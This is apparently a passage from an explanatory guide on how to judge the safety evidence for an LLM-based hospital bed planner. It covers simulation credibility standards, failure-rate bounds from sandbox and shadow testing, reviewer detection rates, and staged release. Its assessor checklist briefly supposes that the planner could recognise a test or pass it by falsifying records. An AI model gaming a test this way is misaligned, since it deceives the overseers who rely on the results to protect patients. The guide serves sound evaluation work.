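A usable question for the bed planner would be "On adult wards, does the planner produce a harmful plan more than once in 1,000 plans?" If the sandbox only helps engineers choose which version to try in shadow mode, its influence is low and a rough simulation will do. If the group would release the planner on sandbox results alone, both the sandbox's influence and the consequence of being wrong are high, so a sandbox that is good enough for choosing a version may not be good enough for deciding on release.

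The FDA distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks that the software correctly implements the mathematical model and that numerical errors are small. It needs no real-world data. Validation compares the model's results with the real world. The hospital group could verify that its sandbox marks a bed as dirty after every discharge, as the rules require, and still fail validation because cleaners on the wards often start before anyone updates the list. Validation data must also be independent of the data used to build the model. If engineers tuned the simulated cleaning times to match March's records, a good match with March is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

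The guidance excludes pure machine-learning models. For a hybrid, it covers only the components based on physics or other known mechanisms. So it would cover at most the part of the sandbox that applies written bed rules, not the language model that plays a coordinator. It also leaves the amount of evidence to be decided case by case, so following its steps makes an argument clear but not necessarily convincing.

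### Spacecraft: the limits of a validated model

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had hit the shuttle during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. The accident investigation board found that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the program. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the prediction, partly because the program had overestimated damage in earlier tests. Those tests used small pieces, so they gave little reason to expect Crater to overestimate the damage from a large one.

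The hospital group would make a similar mistake if it discounted a bad sandbox result for a major incident because it had found that the sandbox overstated failures on quiet days. A transfer factor, like the simulator, applies only in the conditions where somebody has measured it.

NASA's standard contains 43 requirements and, like the FDA's guidance, bases a simulation's importance on how much it influences a decision and on the consequences of that decision. The 2024 revision also separates assessment of the simulator's capability from assessment of its results in a particular use. A capable sandbox, with well-tested code and good validation data, could still give a poor result in one study because somebody loaded an old bed list or did not check whether small changes in the inputs altered the answer.

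*What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide to the standard by the software company Validas, describes credibility levels from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. Keeping these levels separate is more useful than averaging them, because excellent documentation does not compensate for having no comparison with real wards.

NASA (2026) has since approved a handbook that includes guidance on applying the standard to AI models. The handbook's guidance is optional, and the standard's requirements bind a project only if its managers adopt them or its contracts include them. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which checked Claude's rover routes on a virtual replica, has to follow the standard only as far as its contract specifies.

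### Driverless cars: simulation as part of a safety case

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Their central demand, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), is that a car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to show this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and real roads.

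The draft sets no numerical thresholds for overall safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account, quotes requirements such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a site that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that Japan's representative told the forum the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach makes sense for systems that can pass a fixed list of tests and still fail in other situations. But it leaves much to the assessor's judgment, so two authorities could reach different decisions from the same safety case.

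UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs records a late amendment that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools. Authorities may run their own virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, but a proposed explanation of the rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, states that those tests should stay within the tools' capabilities.

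The EU's separate rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, set out in detail how to judge a simulator. They name five properties, which translate easily to the hospital group:

| Property | Question for the bed sandbox |
|---|---|
| Capability | Which events can it simulate, and what could go wrong if the group relies on it? |
| Accuracy | Do its beds empty, fill and become available at the times that ward records show? |
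| Correctness | Are its data and code free of errors? |
| Usability | Do the people running it understand its limits? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it represent the wards where the planner will work? |

The outcome is an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence. If the results are very uncertain, the manufacturer must add a safety margin. The rules also distinguish open-loop tests, in which the surroundings do not respond to the system, from closed-loop tests, in which they do. By this definition, replaying old bed requests one by one is open-loop, and simulating a whole day on the wards is closed-loop.

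If a simulation involves chance, the manufacturer must measure how much its results vary and be able to reproduce a run exactly. Exact reproduction would be difficult with simulated people, because a language model playing a coordinator may answer differently next time, especially if its supplier has updated it. The group would have to fix the model's version and store every conversation. Even then, it might be able to replay a conversation only until a new planner replied differently.

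Monitoring after release tests the original prediction. Every year, the manufacturer must report events per hour or per kilometre and show that these rates are consistent with the safety performance assessed before the car went on sale. This requires it to check for an unexpected transfer factor, and the hours or kilometres provide the exposure count needed for that check.

These rules fit conventional driving software better than a single neural network that handles everything from camera images to steering. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at a UN meeting in October 2026, Japan raised concerns that such systems make it hard to see how a decision arose, reproduce it or find the cause of an accident. An LLM-based planner has the same problems. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework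 rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

### What is in force

The UN rules are two texts with nearly the same technical content. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common standard that each country may write into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United States and China were among those that voted for it, but Sidley's lawyers thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt it as domestic regulation. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it. It is meant for places such as the EU and Japan, where authorities approve vehicles before sale.

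A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which was too early for this regulation.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established on 24 June 2026. Each country decides whether and how to adopt it. |
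| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. |
| FDA guidance and V&V 40 | Guidance final since November 2023. It makes recommendations and does not cover pure machine-learning models. |
| NASA standard and handbook | Current standard approved in March 2024, handbook in February 2026. |
| EU AI Act, testing in real-world conditions | General start date of 2 August 2026. |

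Article 60 of the AI Act allows a company to test certain high-risk systems on real people outside a regulatory sandbox before the systems go on the market. The company needs an approved testing plan and, with limited exceptions, the informed consent of the people involved. It must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last up to six months and may be extended by another six.

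The article applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients. A planner that decides which emergency patient gets a bed first might therefore be covered, while one that only matches patients to suitable beds might not. Decisions must also be reversible. Staff can move a patient out of an open bay, but they cannot reverse an infection that has already spread there.

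### Releasing a system in stages

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026) describes a pilot in which supervision decreases as the system treats more patients. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

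Approval can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. Later review can only find the mistake, though perhaps soon enough to limit the harm. Weekly sampling can show that performance has changed, but most individual mistakes will go unseen.

The numbers of patients are too small to rule out rare harm. If the physician found no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be 3%, and with none in 500 it could still be 0.6%. Checking only a sample of patients would reveal rare errors even more slowly. In a hypothetical case where the physician checks 20 patients a week and the system makes a serious error for one patient in 1,000, it would take 50 weeks on average for such an error to appear in the sample. Much of the protection therefore comes from the short list of treatments, which limits how harmful an undetected mistake can be.

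A hospital could use the same stages with different numbers. At 200 plans a day, the bed planner would pass Utah's 500th patient by the third day, before it had worked through a weekend. The group should base the stages on the evidence it needs, including results from nights, weekends and busy periods, and advance the planner only if the results support it.

### The hospital planner, with numbers

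Suppose the planner is not yet in use and coordinators place patients themselves. The group counts a plan as harmful if it would put a patient who needs isolation in an unsuitable bed, or send a patient to a site that cannot provide the necessary care. Before testing, the group decides not to release the planner if more than one plan in 1,000 could be harmful. At 200 plans a day, that limit equals one harmful plan every five days.

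The planner first handles 3,000 independent simulated cases without producing a harmful plan. By the zero-failure rule, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in the sandbox is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the sandbox predicted performance on the wards perfectly, the planner would only just meet the limit.

The group does not know its transfer factor. For illustration, it uses two from OpenAI's replay of chatbot traffic. The first is 5, the upper end of the range for most forecasts, and the second is 21, the worst error for any behaviour. These raise the bound to 0.5% and 2.1%, or 1 and 4.2 harmful plans a day. Neither factor is an estimate for hospital beds, but they show that the real rate could be far above the group's limit despite the sandbox result, so the group has good reason to gather evidence on real requests.

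It then runs the planner in shadow mode for 30 days. Reviewers check all 6,000 plans and find no harmful ones. If they would have caught every harmful plan, the new bound is 3/6,000, or 0.05%, which is one harmful plan every ten days.

| Evidence | Upper bound | Harmful plans a day, at most | Harmful plans a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean sandbox cases, perfect transfer | 0.1% | 0.2 | 73 |
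| The same, with a transfer factor of 5 | 0.5% | 1 | 365 |
| The same, with a transfer factor of 21 | 2.1% | 4.2 | 1,533 |
| 6,000 clean shadow plans, every harm caught | 0.05% | 0.1 | 37 |
| 6,000 clean shadow plans, half of harms caught | 0.1% | 0.2 | 73 |

The shadow month makes the pessimistic figures implausible even if the reviewers missed most harmful plans. At a rate of 2.1%, the planner would have produced about 126 harmful plans. Reviewers who caught only one in ten would still have found about 13 on average.

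It might seem that the group could add the two sets of results and claim 9,000 clean cases. That is right only if the transfer factor is 1. If a failure is *k* times as common on the wards as in the sandbox, each sandbox case provides only 1/*k* as much evidence about the wards, and the combined bound is

3 / (6,000 + 3,000/*k*)

With *k* = 5, the sandbox results count as 600 extra shadow plans, and the bound falls from 0.05% to about 0.045%. With *k* = 21, they count as 143, and the bound barely changes. By this stage, the sandbox is mainly useful for situations that did not occur during the month. Only about 120 of the 6,000 requests would involve a patient who needs isolation, and the month may have had no outbreak. For these patients alone, the clean month gives an upper bound of 3/120, or 2.5%.

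### When reviewers miss harmful plans

If reviewers catch only a share *d* of harmful plans, the zero-failure bound for *n* plans rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). If they catch half, the bound doubles to 0.1% and the planner again only just meets the limit, which it fails to meet if they catch any fewer.

The group can estimate *d* by secretly adding harmful plans to the ones that reviewers check. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted plans, their detection rate is about 80%, but with so small a sample it could plausibly be as low as 68%. Using that lower figure, the bound is about 0.074%, or 0.15 harmful plans a day. Because this result combines two 95% confidence bounds, the group can claim only about 90% confidence in it.

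Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones. An engineer inventing a bad plan will probably put an infectious patient in an open bay when the record shows the infection. A reviewer will find it much harder to notice an infection that nobody entered in the record. The reviewers should therefore visit a random sample of patients or check later laboratory results, as well as reading plans.

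At five minutes a plan, reviewing the month's output takes 500 hours, or about three people working full time. Tired reviewers lower *d*, so reviewing some of the plans carefully may be more useful than rushing through all of them.

### When the model changes

On day 31, the supplier replaces the planner's language model. The 6,000 clean plans are evidence about the old version. If the group repeats only the sandbox test and the new version passes, its upper bound on the rate of harmful plans is again 0.1% multiplied by an unknown transfer factor. That raises the bound from 0.1 harmful plans a day to 1 or 4.2, depending on which borrowed factor the group uses.

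Pan and colleagues recommend that the written case for a system's reliability state in advance which changes will require new evidence. They would also treat any lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version that the developer must requalify. The UN driving rules avoid part of this problem by assuming that a car's software does not change its driving by learning on the road. A hospital that rents its model over the internet has less control over when the model changes, so its contract should fix the version and require notice of any update.

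The group does not always have to repeat the whole shadow month. If it stored each request with the bed list from that moment, it can run the new version on all 6,000. Suppose 5,400 of the new plans are identical to the old ones. The reviewers have already judged those, so they need to check only the 600 that differ, which takes 50 hours instead of 500. If they find no harmful plans among the 600, the new version has also handled 6,000 requests without a detected harmful plan.

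This shortcut is valid only if the replay reproduces the tools' responses accurately and engineers have not used the same requests to improve the new version. Any mistakes the earlier reviewers made also remain, because nobody rechecks the 5,400 matching plans. A short period of shadow mode would still be worthwhile to reveal problems with live systems, such as a slower model that misses deadlines during the morning rush.

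A new prompt needs the same treatment as a new model, since either can change any plan. But if engineers alter only the function that orders porters, and the planner cannot see the alteration when choosing beds, they can retest that function and keep the evidence about beds. The sandbox needs version control too, because if somebody updates the simulated coordinator at the same time as the planner, a better score could come from either change.

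### Questions for an assessor

The order below saves work, because a bad answer near the top can make the later evidence irrelevant.

| Question | Stop the release if | Narrow the release if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What counts as harm, and what rate is acceptable? | Nobody set a limit before seeing the results. | The definition covers only some uses. Release only those. |
| 2. How severe is the worst failure, and can staff undo it? | It is irreversible, and the sandbox is the only evidence. | Staff can prevent it if they see the plan first. Require approval. |
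| 3. Did the tests use the version that will go live? | The model or prompt has changed since, and nobody has retested it. | The change affects one separate function. Switch that function off. |
| 4. Which conditions did the tests cover? | Nobody can list them. | Some wards or seasons are missing. Exclude them for now. |
| 5. Has anyone compared the sandbox with real use? | It missed serious failures that occur in real use, and the case still depends on it. | There is no comparison. Use the sandbox to find faults, and base any failure rate on real requests. |
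| 6. What is the upper bound, after allowing for related cases and transfer? | It exceeds the limit. | It meets the limit only for some patients. |
| 7. Could the planner recognise the test or cheat? | It passed by falsifying records, and it can still do so. | Nobody can rule it out. Remove permissions it does not need. |
| 8. How many planted mistakes did the reviewers catch? | Nobody checked, and the case depends on their finding no harm. | They often missed one kind. Send those cases to a coordinator. |
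| 9. What happens when the planner's own decisions fill the beds? | A simulated day ends in a dangerous shortage. | Nobody has tested this. Start at one site with a share of the requests. |
| 10. Who will notice a failure, and who takes over? | Nobody can switch the planner off and continue safely. | Cover is available only during the day. Release it only for those hours. |

In the example, the planner passes question 6 on the shadow evidence if the reviewers' estimated detection rate is sound. If the tests covered only adult wards in summer and the group has not simulated a whole day, questions 4 and 9 would limit the release to adult wards at one site until winter data arrive. The small number of isolation cases is a reason to have the validator check every plan before use and a coordinator confirm each isolation patient's record.

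After release, the group should keep comparing results with its prediction. At a true rate of 0.05%, it would expect three harmful plans in the next 6,000. Eight or more would occur only about 1% of the time at that rate, so a count that high would contradict the prediction. The group should investigate even the first harmful plan, because its cause may already be affecting other patients.

### When waiting also causes harm

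Each of these checks delays a release, and patients receive the existing care in the meantime. That care can be poor, as the treatment errors in Kenyan clinics without AI Consult showed. If a better system is available, holding it back until its safety is almost certain can do more harm than releasing it with known flaws.

The hospital example allows a rough estimate of the harm from waiting for more evidence. By the earlier figures, coordinators misplace 73 isolation patients a year on their own and 44 with the planner's advice. To support a bound of one harmful plan in 10,000, the group would need 30,000 shadow plans with no harmful plan among them, which would take another 120 days. If the expected benefit is real, waiting that long would put nine or ten more patients in unsuitable beds.

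A harmful status quo also means the group only has to show that the planner causes fewer harmful plans than coordinators do. That can take much less evidence than showing that harmful plans are extremely rare. At their usual rate, coordinators would misplace about six isolation patients during the shadow month. Suppose blinded reviewers found those six mistakes and none by the planner. If the planner and the coordinators were equally prone to error, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that all six mistakes were the coordinators'. Missed mistakes would weaken this comparison, but they would not bias it if reviewers missed the same share on both sides.

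A planner should be compared with the care patients would get without it. On a ward with no bed coordinator at night, that means a busy nurse with a telephone. The UN's "competent and careful" driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. A strict standard protects the public from a mediocre product, but it can also keep out one that would improve on what happens now.

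However, poor existing care doesn't show that a new system helps. In the Nigerian study, health workers' plans often contained errors, but the language model's feedback barely helped. A planner's failures may also be more closely linked than people's. One coordinator's mistake usually affects one patient, whereas a faulty update could cause the same mistake at every site at once.

The case for early use is therefore stronger than the case for using the planner everywhere at once. The group could introduce it one ward at a time, in random order, so that some patients benefit immediately and the remaining wards provide a fair comparison. The possible benefit is greatest in the wards where misplacements are most common, but those wards may also have the fewest experienced staff to catch a bad plan, so the group might have to send them extra reviewers first.
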